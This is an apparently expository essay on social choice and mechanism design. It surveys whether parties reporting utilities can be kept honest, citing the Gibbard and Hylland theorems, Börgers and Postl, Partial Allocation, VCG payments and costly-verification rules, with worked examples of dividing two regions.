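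### Would the parties reach an equilibrium?

Parties that submit sealed reports once have to guess what the others will report, and if they guess wrong, they may not end up in an equilibrium. The egalitarian rule shows what can go wrong in the two-region example. Suppose each party either reports honestly or imitates the other's true values. (A party that imitates an honest rival stops just short of an exact copy, to avoid a tie.)

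| A | B | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Imitates B | Honest | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Honest | Imitates A | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Imitates B | Imitates A | 42.9 | 42.9 |

If each party imitates the other, the rule divides the regions as if their preferences were swapped. A receives R2 and some of R1, B receives the rest of R1, and both do worse than they would with half of each region. Each party wants to lie if the other is honest and to be honest if the other lies. The two stable results therefore favour different parties, and they match the top and bottom rows of the table of market prices. Both parties know this, so each has a reason to commit publicly to a misreport first.

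The theorems also assume that every party finds its best reply. Under the egalitarian rule and the Nash solution, a party that fails to do so but reports honestly still gets at least half of its true total when there are two parties. The range rule doesn't guarantee this. Suppose A honestly reports that it values the two regions at 80 and 20 points, with utility proportional to its share of each. B reports the same values but claims to be fully satisfied by any bundle worth 99 of the 100 points. Up to that level, B's normalized utility rises slightly faster than A's for every share of either region, so the rule gives B a bundle worth 99 points and leaves A with 1. A could have prevented this by submitting a capped report of its own.

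## Is there any rule under which honesty is always best?

Several rules are strategy-proof, meaning that honesty is each party's best report whatever the others do, but they either use little of what the parties report or limit the possible outcomes. A dictator has no reason to lie, and neither do parties who choose between two options by majority vote. Strategy-proofness is harder to achieve when a group wants to choose among three or more options and take everyone's values into account.

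### Rankings, with and without chance

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the best-known theorem on this problem in 1973 and 1975. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) restates it for rules that collect a ranking from each voter and select one option without chance. For any such rule, at least one of three things is true: some voter can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences, one voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, or the rule never selects more than two different options.

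The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order. Honesty can be safe if the options lie along a line, such as possible budgets for a single project, and every voter prefers options closer to their own ideal. The group can then choose the median of the reported ideals, and nobody gains by lying. Disagreements between parties with different values rarely fit this pattern.

Gibbard's original proof covers every kind of ballot, so collecting utility numbers instead of rankings does not avoid the problem. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, some party will have preferences for which no single report is best against everything the others might do. This applies to the range and variance rules and to any other normalization rule that selects one option without using chance.

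In the 1977 article, a rule turns the rankings into a probability for each option. Gibbard proves that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a random mixture of two types. Under a "unilateral" rule, only one voter's ballot has an effect, and under a "duple" rule, only two fixed options can win. For example, a group could draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. Lying could only hurt a voter, but with three options, an option that everybody likes best would be left out of the vote a third of the time.

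Suppose the group also requires that an option have no chance of winning if everyone prefers some other option to it. Gibbard shows that, with three or more options, the only strategy-proof rules left are random dictatorships, which are mixtures of dictatorships. Honesty is always best under these rules because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome.

### Reports of utility do not help either

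Gibbard's 1977 theorem applies to ranking ballots, so it leaves open whether lotteries could do better if they used strength of preference. Aanund Hylland answered this question in an unpublished 1980 paper. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives a new proof under slightly narrower assumptions. It assumes that there are at least three options, that each voter has a single favourite, and that a voter may have any utilities that put the best option at 1 and the worst at 0. The rule must also be unanimous, meaning that an option wins for certain if it is everyone's favourite. Under these conditions, the only strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships, in which each voter has a fixed chance of deciding the outcome.

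These reports are already on the range rule's scale, so the result holds after normalization. Unanimity is also a much weaker requirement than maximizing a sum.

The proof starts with two parties. A's favourite is X and B's is Y, but B values X at 0.99 and every other option much lower. B could pretend that X is its favourite, and unanimity would then give B an outcome worth 0.99. Honesty must be worth at least as much, so the rule has to put nearly all the probability on X and Y. Now suppose X's share of that probability depended on how A rates the options it likes less than X. A would report whichever ratings made X most likely, so the share cannot depend on them. Dutta and colleagues then show that A's favourite gets the same share whatever the two favourites are, and that an option which is nobody's favourite gets nothing. They extend the result to more parties by induction. (In a 2008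 erratum, Dutta and colleagues replaced one step of the proof, which had interchanged two limits without justification.)

The argument depends on utilities that come arbitrarily close to 1. Dutta and colleagues show that if different utilities always differ by at least some amount η, a strategy-proof rule for two parties and three options can sometimes give a compromise that is neither party's favourite a probability of up to η/(1 + η). This is about 9% if utilities differ by at least 0.1, and about 1% if they differ by at least 0.01. The minimum difference has to hold for the parties' true utilities, so a designer can't achieve the same result by rounding the reports.

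### Two options

Hylland's theorem doesn't cover a choice between two options, where majority voting is strategy-proof. Strength of preference has no influence there either. Suppose two parties mildly prefer building a road, and a third would lose its home. Under majority voting, the road is built. Range and variance normalization also remove strength of preference when there are only two options, and a rule that used the raw numbers would not be strategy-proof. A party that wants the road will submit whatever report makes the road most likely, however little it cares, so a strategy-proof rule must treat all reports in favour of the road alike.

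Schmitz and Tröger (2010) prove in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that, under any strategy-proof rule that treats all parties alike, the probability of choosing an option depends only on how many parties prefer it and never falls as that number rises.

Bayesian incentive compatibility allows slightly more, because it requires only that honesty be best on average. If the parties' utilities are independent, a rule may respond to intensities as long as each party's own intensity does not change its chance of getting its way, averaged over the other reports. Schmitz and Tröger show that when the two options have equal prospects beforehand, no such rule gives the parties higher expected utility than a majority vote.

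General knowledge about how much people care can still help. If members of a minority usually care more than members of the majority, the group may do better by tossing a coin unless the majority is large. That rule relies on what everyone knows about such disputes, so no one has to report how much they care.

### The price of random dictatorship

Random dictatorship treats the parties fairly before the draw, but it cannot select a compromise that is nobody's favourite. If two parties each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third option at 0.9, each gets 0.5 in expectation, whereas the third option would give each 0.9.

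The loss can be far greater with more parties. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, and all of them rank the one remaining option second. Random dictatorship never selects that option. If each voter values their favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.9 and everything else at 0, each voter's expected utility is 0.001 instead of the 0.9 they would get from the shared second choice.

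When the outcome can be a mixture, a group can replace the lottery with fixed shares. A party that would have had a 30% chance of being the dictator directs 30% of the budget to its favourite project. For parties whose utility is proportional to spending, the expected value is the same, and nobody risks losing everything. The compromise still gets nothing, because every party spends its share on its own favourite.

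### Honest division of resources

Hylland's theorem assumes that a party can have any preferences over the options, but a party that cares only about its own bundle is indifferent between all divisions that give it the same bundle. Dividing private goods therefore needs separate theorems.

James Schummer (1997), in *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains of exchange economies*, shows that if a rule for dividing divisible resources between two parties is strategy-proof and efficient, then one party always gets everything. Efficient means that no other division would make one party better off without hurting the other. The result holds even if the designer knows that each party's utility is a weighted sum of the amounts it receives, as in the two-region example.

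*On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems* (Lin Zhou, 1990) studies lotteries that assign indivisible objects to an equal number of parties, one each. With three or more parties, no rule is strategy-proof, efficient in expected utility, and fair in the sense that parties with the same utilities get the same expected utility. The probabilities can be read as shares of divisible resources only if every party must receive the same total quantity. Schummer's theorem is therefore the relevant one for dividing regions freely between two parties.

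A fair rule under which honesty is always best has to give up some efficiency. In the two-region example (80 and 20 for A, 60 and 40 for B), giving each party half of each region requires no reports, but the total value is 100, compared with 120 under the range rule when both parties report honestly.

The parties can recover part of the difference without an incentive to lie if the rule also lets them trade at a fixed rate. Suppose they may swap one unit of R1 for two units of R2 if both agree. A trades its half of R2 for a quarter of R1, which leaves A with 60 and B with 55. Neither can change the rate, so lying could only make a party miss a trade it wants or accept one it doesn't.

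The weakness is that someone has to set the rate without using the reports. If B valued the regions at 70 and 30, both parties would want to buy R1 at that rate, so they wouldn't trade, even though both could have gained from trading at three to one.

### Why a compromise is hard to elicit

Suppose again that two parties, A and B, have opposed favourites, each worth 1 to one party and 0 to the other, and that there is one compromise, which A values at 0.6 and B at 0.3. If both report honestly, the compromise totals 0.9 and each favourite totals 1, so the range rule rejects the compromise. If the rule breaks the tie between the favourites with a coin toss, each party's expected value is 0.5. If A instead reports 0.8 for the compromise, its total rises to 1.1 and it wins. A then gets 0.6 and B gets 0.3.

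Here exaggeration means overstating the value of the compromise, but understating it can also help a party. If B valued the compromise at 0.45, honest reports would sum to 1.05 and the compromise would win. B could then report 0.3, force the coin toss, and raise its expected value from 0.45 to 0.5. Parties that value the compromise above 0.5 want to overstate its value, and those that value it below 0.5 want to understate it.

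Under a simpler rule, each party says whether it prefers the compromise to the coin toss, and they get the compromise only if both say yes. Honesty is always best under this rule, and two parties who value the compromise at 0.9 will get it. The rule doesn't contradict Hylland's theorem because it assumes that everyone already knows how the parties rank the options.

Without that knowledge, a party can lie about its ranking. Suppose A values Z at 1, X at 0.95 and Y at 0, while B values Y at 1, Z at 0.6 and X at 0. If both are honest, there is no acceptable compromise, and a coin toss between Z and Y gives A an expected value of 0.5. If A claims to prefer X to Z, Z looks like a compromise that both parties prefer to a coin toss between X and Y. A then gets Z for certain, and B gets 0.6, which is 0.2 less than it would expect from the toss between Z and Y.

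### What honesty on average allows

Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, study the case where everyone knows that the two parties' rankings are opposed, but each party alone knows how much the compromise is worth to it. The two values are independent draws from the same distribution, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Börgers and Postl prove that no Bayesian incentive compatible rule selects the compromise exactly when doing so maximizes a weighted sum of utilities.

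Their explanation uses probability in place of money. To stop a party from overstating the value of the compromise, the rule has to lower the chance of that party's favourite when it raises the chance of the compromise. If the two parties have unequal weights, the efficient rule never selects the favourite of the party with less weight, so that party has no chance of its favourite to give up.

With equal weights, both parties can give up a chance of their favourite in exchange for the compromise, but the probabilities needed to keep both honest add up to more than 1. Consider a rule that selects the compromise when the two reports total more than 1. Otherwise, it gives A's favourite a probability of 1 minus B's report, and B's favourite a probability of 1 minus A's report. In the example where A values the compromise at 0.6 and B values it at 0.3, A's favourite would get a probability of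 0.7. A would then have no reason to overstate the compromise, which is worth only 0.6 to it. But B's favourite would need a probability of 0.4, bringing the total to 1.1. Börgers and Postl show that every efficient and incentive-compatible rule would need the same average probabilities as this one, and that these always add up to more than 1. If the parties' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average total across all three options is 7/6.

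Respecting this limit reduces total utility only slightly. Using a grid of 80 possible values per party, Börgers and Postl computed the best incentive-compatible rule for evenly spread values and equal weights. It makes nearly the same choices as the efficient rule, except that it rejects the compromise when one party values the compromise at less than about 0.07. Its average total utility is about 0.015% lower than the efficient rule's. The loss stayed below 0.025% for all 100 distributions they tried.

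The next table compares this rule with simpler ones when values are evenly spread. The averages in the first two rows are calculations from the same set-up, not results from the article.

| Rule | When it selects the compromise | Average total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule that uses only rankings | With a fixed probability | 1.000 |
| Consent | When both values exceed 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Best incentive-compatible rule | When the sum exceeds 1, unless one value is very low | 1.1665 |
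| Honest range rule | When the sum exceeds 1 | 1.1667 |

A ranking rule does badly here because the parties' rankings never change, so it must use the same lottery every time. Kim's 2017 result for symmetric options shows that cardinal rules can outperform ranking rules even when the rankings vary.

Börgers and Postl's best rule succeeds almost completely only if the designer knows how the parties' values are distributed. The probabilities it assigns to the two favourites follow no apparent pattern, so the parties would find it hard to check that honesty is in their interest. If either party's beliefs differ from the designer's, an honest report may no longer be best for that party.

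In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) prove that, for any number of parties and options, only dictatorships are both ex ante efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible. A rule is ex ante efficient if, before anyone learns their own values, no other rule would raise one party's expected utility without lowering another's. Their main assumption is that every combination of utilities between 0 and 1 is possible, and they allow the parties' utilities to be correlated.

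This theorem counts less against normalized rules than it first appears to. Ex ante efficiency requires maximizing a weighted sum of raw utilities, so a party should have more influence on days when it cares more. In the proof, a party gains by reporting 1 for its best option and 0 for its worst when its true values for both lie in between. Range normalization makes that lie pointless because it rescales every party's report to run from 0 to 1, but it also ignores how much each party has at stake. The theorem is also consistent with honesty being best under the variance rule when all close races are equally likely, because that rule does not maximize a weighted sum of raw utilities. Börgers and Postl's result is more damaging to the range rule, since their parties' utilities already run from 0 to 1.

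### Setting the scale by what each party costs the others

The rules considered so far compute a party's scale from its own report. Braverman (2021), in *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, proposes a procedure that finds the scale from the outcome instead. Parties report utility functions and receive equal budgets of tokens. In each of many rounds, every party chooses a weight for its utilities, usually through a learning algorithm. The organizer looks for the outcome with the largest weighted sum of utilities and charges each party tokens for the loss its participation causes the others.

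If the procedure settles, every party has either got all it wants or spent its whole budget. Normalization then equalizes the average loss that parties impose on one another, whereas the range rule equalizes the gap between best and worst. Multiplying a report by ten has no lasting effect, because the party would need a weight one-tenth as large to get the same result.

Braverman proves that honesty is approximately the best policy if the procedure converges. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a party could have gained at most ε by spending its tokens differently. Then, under a further condition on the organizer's search method, a different report could improve the party's choice from the menu it faced by at most 2ε. Braverman does not expect a general proof of convergence, but participants can check afterwards whether a particular run converged.

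He also obtains an exact result for assigning n items to n parties by lottery, one item each. There is always some set of weights for which these charges are the prices of a competitive equilibrium with equal incomes. The weights serve as a normalization and depend on everybody's utilities.

The guarantee concerns a party's choice from a given menu, but with only two parties, a false report can change the menu. The two regions show this, assuming the procedure settles on equal payments. With honest reports, A's utilities get three quarters of the weight of B's, so the weighted values of R1 and R2 are 60 and 15 for A, and 60 and 40 for B. The price of R1 is 60 tokens, so A pays 37.5 for five eighths of it and B pays 22.5 for the rest. B also receives all of R2 for 15 tokens, its weighted value to A. The division is worth 50 to A and 62.5 to B.

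If A instead submits a report almost identical to B's, B has to pay about 40 tokens for R2. To keep the payments equal, A's share of R1 rises to about five sixths, worth 66.7. B's share falls by the same amount, leaving B with 50. Braverman's procedure gives stronger protection when there are many parties and each has little effect on the prices.

### Voting by lottery after bargaining

Random dictatorship misses compromises because parties vote without negotiating. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) adds negotiation before the vote. A person who is unsure which moral theory is true imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, and then each casts one vote. Under "proportional chances voting", an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes.

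In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters and which favours pork pie, 30% to one that permits only linguine with clams, 10% to one that permits only lentil curry, and 20% to one that merely forbids pork. The delegates who favour pork pie can't ignore the others, because every vote for another dish makes that dish more likely. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably agree on lentil curry, which none of them strongly opposes.

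The lottery also protects parties that refuse a deal. In the earlier example, where A values the compromise at 0.6 and B at 0.3, B can reject it and vote for its own favourite, which secures an expected value of 0.5 whatever A claims. Two parties who both value a compromise at 0.9 can agree to vote for it, but the deal must be binding. Otherwise, either could raise its expected value from 0.9 to 0.95 by switching its vote back to its favourite while the other kept to the deal.

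Newberry and Ord do not want to run the lottery, since it might select an option with hardly any support. They stipulate that the delegates bargain as if the lottery will decide, and then the option with the most votes wins. They suggest in a footnote that one could avoid the delegates' incentive to misrepresent their preferences in a similar way. This is coherent for imagined delegates, but real representatives would discover the true rule, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge. A party with a majority would then have no reason to compromise, so real parties would have to hold the lottery and accept the result.

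Bargaining also reintroduces the incentive to misreport. Suppose one compromise is worth 0.9 to A and 0.6 to B, while another is worth 0.6 to A and 0.9 to B. Both parties prefer either compromise to the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. A can claim that the second compromise is worth only 0.4 to it, less than the coin toss. If B believes this and accepts the first, A gets 0.9. If B makes the corresponding claim about the first compromise and neither gives way, they vote for their favourites and end up with the coin toss.

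A cleverer bargaining procedure can't remove this problem. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a rule could take the parties' reported values as inputs and apply their equilibrium strategies for them. Honest reporting would then be an equilibrium with the same outcomes, which economists call the revelation principle. Börgers and Postl's impossibility result therefore covers every form of bargaining between two parties in their setting.

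They also calculate the best incentive-compatible rule when neither party can end up with less than it expects from a coin toss, as is the case for two equal parties under proportional chances voting. For evenly spread values, this rule selects the compromise only if the two values add up to at least 1.25. It loses about 2.2% of the efficient total, roughly 150 times as much as the best rule without this protection. Two parties who both value the compromise at 0.6 would get no more in total than from the coin toss, even though both would prefer the compromise.

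## Can honesty be secured by withholding resources, charging payments or checking claims?

Schummer's theorem implies that if two parties always do best by being honest and neither takes everything, some value must be wasted. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, use this waste as an incentive to be honest. Their Partial Allocation mechanism withholds part of what each party would otherwise receive, withholding more from parties whose presence harms the others more.

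### The Partial Allocation mechanism

For parties with equal weights, the mechanism has three steps:

1. Find the division that maximizes the product of the parties' reported utilities. With additive values, this is the equal-income competitive division.
2. For each party i, find the division that would maximize the product of the other parties' utilities if i were absent.
3. Give party i a fraction f(i) of every part of its bundle from step 1 and discard the rest, where f(i) is the product of the others' utilities in step 1 divided by the product of their utilities in step 2.

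The fraction never exceeds 1, because the others could always keep their bundles from step 1 if i left.

To see why honesty is best, suppose that half a bundle is worth half as much as the whole. Party i then ends up with f(i) times the value of its bundle, which equals

(i's true value in step 1 × product of the others' reported values in step 1) / (product of the others' reported values in step 2).

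Party i's report has no effect on the denominator, so i wants the numerator to be as large as possible. If i reports honestly, step 1 maximizes this numerator. A false report can't make the numerator any larger, whatever the others report. Multiplying a report by ten changes nothing, since it multiplies the product by ten for every possible division.

The mechanism also limits how much a party can lose. If a division maximizes the product of utilities, then in any move to another division, the parties' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. When party i leaves, it loses 100% of its value, so the others' percentage gains can add up to at most 100%. The fraction f(i) is 1 divided by the product of the factors by which the others' utilities grow. For a given sum of gains, this product is largest when all n − 1 of them gain equally, so

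f(i) ≥ 1 / (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n − 1).

The bound is 1/2 for two parties and 4/9 for three, and it falls towards 1/e, about 0.368, as the number of parties grows. Each party therefore keeps at least 1/e of its value in step 1. With only one resource, each party keeps exactly the fraction given by the bound.

The loss is uneven when parties have unequal weights. If two parties with weights of 90% and 10% divide a single resource, the larger party keeps 77% of its share and the smaller party keeps 39% under the formula for weighted parties.

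### What honesty costs in the two regions

In the two-region example, step 1 gives A five sixths of R1, worth 66.7 to A, and gives B the rest, worth 50 to B. A's presence reduces B's value from 100 to 50, so A keeps 1/2 of its bundle. B's presence reduces A's value from 100 to 66.7, so B keeps 2/3 of its bundle. Each party ends up with a value of 33.3. The mechanism discards 47% of R1 and a third of R2, and both parties would have been better off with half of each region, which is worth 50 to each.

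In return, lying no longer helps. If B falsely reports 75 and 25, which benefited it under the competitive rule, it still gets a bundle worth 60 in step 1. But A's value drops to 53.3, so B keeps only 53.3% of the bundle. This leaves B with 32, less than it gets by being honest.

The mechanism does much better when the parties want different things. With two parties, each receives a value equal to the product of the two step-1 values divided by 100. If A values the regions at 80 and 20 while B values them at 20 and 80, each gets its favourite region and keeps 80% of it, worth 64. If the values are 99 and 1 for A and 1 and 99 for B, each gets 98. Partial Allocation beats an equal split when the product of the step-1 values exceeds 5,000, for example when both are above 70.7. Parties that compete for the same region harm each other greatly, so they lose much of it.

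Cole and colleagues prove that, with additive values, no party prefers another's final bundle to its own. This guarantee means little in the two-region example, where each party would prefer an equal split to the result.

Cole and colleagues show that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee every party more than (n + 1)/(2n) of its value in step 1, which is 3/4 for two parties and falls towards 1/2 for many. Suppose two parties have different favourite items, each worth 50 to the party that favours it, and each party's remaining 50 points are spread evenly over a large number of other items. Each should get its favourite and half of the rest, worth about 75. Now suppose one party pretends to value all items equally. The fair division for these reports leaves the other party with only its favourite and gives the liar everything else. A rule that guarantees a fraction r must therefore give the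 liar about r of those items, which it truly values at 100r. Under a strategy-proof rule, either party must get at least as much by reporting honestly. Since they can't both get more than 75, r can't exceed 3/4.

### Many parties and few resources

When many parties want the same few resources, Partial Allocation discards nearly two thirds of the resources. Cole and colleagues propose the Strong Demand Matching mechanism for these cases. Each party gets one unit of token money, every resource starts at a price of 1, and each party asks for the resource that offers it the most value per token. A resource with price p can serve up to p parties, rounded down to a whole number. The organizer raises the prices of over-demanded resources until every party can be served, then gives each party 1/p of its resource and discards any remainder.

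The procedure stops at the lowest prices at which it can serve everyone, and Cole and colleagues prove that no party can gain by lying. Each party gets at least a fraction min(p*/⌈p*⌉) of its value in the competitive equilibrium, where p* is a resource's equilibrium price, ⌈p*⌉ is that price rounded up to a whole number, and the minimum is taken over all resources. This fraction is close to 1 when every price is high.

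In the earlier case with ten regions and 100 parties, ten of which care about only one region each, every region has a competitive price of 10. The fraction is therefore 10/10, and each party gets its whole competitive value. Partial Allocation would give each party only 37% of that value. Cole and colleagues had in mind the Czechoslovak privatization of the early 1990s, when over 90% of eligible citizens bought vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. A negotiation among a handful of value systems is less favourable. In the two-region example, the price of R1 rises to 1.5, where B becomes indifferent between the regions. A gets two thirds of R1, worth 53.3, and B gets R2, worth 40.

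### How close can honest rules for two parties come to the best total?

In 2010, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer studied strategy-proof rules for dividing items between two parties without payments or prior knowledge of their values. They asked what share of the highest possible normalized total such a rule can guarantee. If each party's values add up to 100, an equal split guarantees only half, because its total is always 100 and the best total can be almost 200. Cheung's *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior* (2016) reports that for two divisible items, Guo and Conitzer found a rule that guarantees 82.8% and showed by computer that no strategy-proof rule that hands out everything can guarantee more than 84.1%.

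Under their rules, the organizer tosses a coin and uses the winner's report to pick the winner's best bundle from a menu fixed in advance. The loser gets what is left. The loser's report has no effect, so honesty is always best. With divisible resources, the parties can average the two outcomes instead of tossing a coin. But as the number of items grows, the best guarantee from rules of this kind falls to one half, which is no better than an equal split.

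Cheung designed a rule for two items that guarantees 5/6, or 83.3%. He also lowered the upper limit for rules that hand out everything to within a billionth of 5/6, so such rules can barely improve on his. His rule is equivalent to averaging two choices from a menu. In the two-region example, A would choose all of R1 and none of R2, while B would choose 77% of R1 and 60% of R2. Averaging A's choice with what B's choice leaves over gives A 62% of R1 and 20% of R2, and B gets the rest. Both get more value than they would from an equal split.

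Withholding a little can help even here. Cheung constructs a rule that sometimes leaves part of an item unallocated and guarantees at least 83.37%, slightly more than 5/6. He gives 86.4% as the upper limit for such rules.

For any number of items, Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel had already raised the guarantee from one half to two thirds. Their rule computes both the Partial Allocation result and an equal split, then chooses the one with the higher total. This choice creates no new incentive to lie, although choosing between two strategy-proof rules can do so in general. Under each result, the two parties always receive equal normalized values, so both prefer the result with the higher total.

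The rule does worst when one party is almost indifferent between the items and the other cares about only one. If A values two items at 99 and 1 while B values both at 50, Partial Allocation takes away half of A's item and the total value is 99, compared with 100 for an equal split and 149 for the best division. Cheung adds versions of Partial Allocation with unequal weights for the parties, which reduce the loss in some cases and increase it in others. Averaging these with the original rule raises the guarantee from 66.7% to 67.8%.

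The next table compares the rules in the two-region example. The figures are calculated from the published procedures.

| Rule | Value to A | Value to B | Total | Is honesty always best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range rule, honest reports | 80.0 | 40.0 | 120.0 | No |
| Competitive division, honest reports | 66.7 | 50.0 | 116.7 | No |
| Cheung's rule for two items | 53.2 | 55.1 | 108.3 | Yes |
| Better of Partial Allocation and equal split | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | Yes |
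| Strong Demand Matching | 53.3 | 40.0 | 93.3 | Yes |
| Partial Allocation | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | Yes |

Comparing the honest rules only with the top row would be unfair, because exaggeration lowers that total to 100 if the parties can only divide points, and to between 112.5 and 116.7 in the equilibria that Sobel describes. Partial Allocation's total of 66.7 is lower than any of these, so in this example the parties would be better off tolerating exaggeration than using Partial Allocation to prevent it. Cheung's rule is more attractive, especially to parties that doubt they would find a good equilibrium, but its guarantee of 5/6 applies only to two parties and two items.

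### Would the organizer really discard the rest?

Once the reports are in, all parties have a reason to ask for the discarded resources. In the two-region example, they could divide almost half of R1 and a third of R2 without making anyone worse off. If they expect the organizer to agree, the proof of honesty no longer holds, because a party no longer loses resources for the harm it does. The organizer could give the resources to outsiders instead. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing*, a 2019 article on dividing goods while splitting as few of them as possible, notes the drawback that parties might then have to share goods with the organizer, the government or the public.

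The proof also assumes that each party cares only about its own bundle. A person dividing an inheritance may fit this description, but many value systems do not. Suppose one party wants R1 left wild. It gains when the organizer takes land away from its rival and leaves it empty, so it might report whatever makes the rival lose the most. A party that objects to how its rival would use the land has a similar incentive.

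Finally, the organizer has to know how a party's value falls when its bundle shrinks. If returns are known to diminish so that halving a bundle reduces its value by only 30%, for example, the organizer can discard more of it to produce the intended loss. But if only the party knows how quickly its returns diminish, it can lie about that too.

### Paying for the harm to others

Partial Allocation is closely related to Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, a well-known way to give parties a reason to report honestly when they have money. Under VCG, the organizer chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each party the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total.

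Suppose the numbers for the two regions are amounts of money, in millions. A gets R1 and B gets R2. B would have 100 without A but has only 40 with A, so A pays the difference of 60. A would have 100 without B but has only 80 with B, so B pays 20. After paying, each party is 20 ahead. If B falsely reports that R1 is worth 90 to it, B gets both regions but must pay the 100 that A loses. The regions are worth exactly 100 to B, so its net gain falls from 20 to zero.

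A party's final position equals its own value plus the others' reported values, minus an amount it can't influence. When it reports honestly, the organizer maximizes what the party wants to maximize. The same argument applies to Partial Allocation, with products instead of sums, and Cole and colleagues show that taking logarithms turns one into the other. Under Partial Allocation, the logarithm of a party's final value is the logarithm of its step-1 value minus the loss it causes the others, measured in logarithms of their values, so discarding a share of the bundle serves as the payment.

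With VCG payments, the organizer doesn't need to normalize reports, because they are all stated in money. B can multiply its numbers by ten, but it then has to pay for what it wins. However, payments require several things that rival value systems may not have.

Payments need a good that every party values and can hand over, and whose value to a party doesn't depend on the outcome. If the parties care only about the regions, money is useful to them only for buying back parts of those regions. Some parties may also refuse money for something they consider a serious wrong, such as the destruction of a sacred site.

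The parties must also accept money as a common measure. An organizer who adds up amounts of money treats a million as equally important to everyone. A rich party can offer ten times as much as a poor one for a region that matters equally to both, so differences in wealth bring back the problem that normalization was meant to solve. Partial Allocation avoids this because a percentage of a bundle means the same thing on any scale. Cole and colleagues point out that with payments alone, the organizer would have to learn each party's scale before setting the charges.

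Finally, the money has to go to someone whose reports don't affect the amount. In the example, the organizer collects 80 of the 120 million in value that the division creates. If it gave A's payment to B, B could gain by reporting 79 for R1 instead of 60. B would still lose R1, but the payment B receives from A would rise from 60 to 79.

Braverman's procedure gives each party an equal token budget, which removes the influence of wealth. But because the tokens have no use outside the procedure, a party has reason to save them only if it has a better use for them in a later round.

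### Checking claims at a cost

An organizer can sometimes find out whether a claim is true. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) models an organizer with one object to give away, which every party wants. Each party privately knows how much the organizer would gain by giving it the object. There are no payments, but the organizer can check any party's claim for a fee.

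The best rule picks a favoured party and a threshold in advance. If every other party's claim is below the threshold, the favoured party gets the object without any checks. Otherwise, the organizer checks the party with the highest claim and gives it the object only if the claim is true. Suppose A is the favoured party and the threshold is 60. If B claims 50 and C claims 40, A gets the object, whatever A claims. If B claims 70 and nobody claims more, the organizer checks B.

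No party can gain by lying under this rule. If B or C exaggerates enough to win, the organizer discovers the lie, and understating can only lose them the object. A can't influence whether the others stay below the threshold, and if one of them exceeds it, A wins only if its own claim is the highest and true. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that all optimal rules are essentially random mixtures of rules like this one, so when several choices of favoured party are equally good, the organizer could pick one by lot.

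*A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) shows that, in this setting, any rule under which honesty is best on average has an equivalent rule under which honesty is best whatever the others report. The organizer can therefore insist on the stronger property without losing anything.

Sometimes the organizer can check claims only after the award, and can't take back the whole benefit. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) studies this case. When there are many parties, the best rule shortlists everyone who claims more than some threshold, adds a fraction of those who claim less, and draws the winner at random from the shortlist. Including some parties with weak claims gives them a reason not to exaggerate. Suppose the penalty removes 70% of the prize's value. A party with a weak claim that gets onto the shortlist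 by lying still keeps 30% of the prize if it wins. If the organizer shortlists honest weak claimants 30% of the time, they can expect the same benefit without lying.

These results could help with the problem of stakes if the claims concern facts. In the earlier example of the road, an inspector can check where it would run and who would lose a home, but not whether a party's utility for a compromise is 0.6 or 0.8. The party's past choices provide some evidence, but only if it made them before it had a reason to create a misleading record.

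### When exaggeration is possible but costly

Even without checks, a false claim may take some effort. In *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, Li and Qiu (2026) cite firms that set up shell companies to appear larger when bidding for public contracts, and applicants for public housing who hide their income. In their model, an organizer has k identical items for n parties. Each party alone knows its true merit θ and shows the organizer a signal s. Showing its true merit or less does not reduce its payoff, but showing more reduces it by η · (s − θ), where an item is worth 1. The organizer wants to give the items to the parties with the most merit but also cares about the parties' welfare, which falls when they waste effort inflating their signals.

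If a party's chance of winning rises only slowly with merit, it loses more than it gains by inflating its signal, so the organizer can rank parties by merit. Where the chance would rise faster, the organizer can either give the item to the party with the highest signal and accept the waste from inflation, or randomize so that each extra unit of signal raises the chance of winning by exactly η, which leaves no reason to inflate. Li and Qiu prove that within any range of merit, the optimal rule uses one of these extremes and never randomizes just enough to reduce inflation without eliminating it.

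For example, suppose two parties compete for one item, η is 1, and each party's merit lies between 0 and 1 and is below θ with probability θ². If the party with higher merit always wins, a party with merit θ has a winning chance of θ². Above 0.5, this chance rises faster than the cost of inflation, so parties with merit above 0.5 inflate. A party with merit 0.8 wins 64% of the time and incurs an inflation cost of 0.09, for a net benefit of 0.55.

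Now suppose the organizer randomizes between parties whose merits are both between 0.3 and about 0.86, still giving the better one the higher chance. A party with merit 0.8 then wins 59% of the time and spends nothing. Averaged over all merits, each party gains about 0.035, while the winner's expected merit falls by only 0.006. Parties above 0.86 still inflate, but they spend less. (The set-up is from the article, but the cut-off of 0.3 and the resulting figures are not.)

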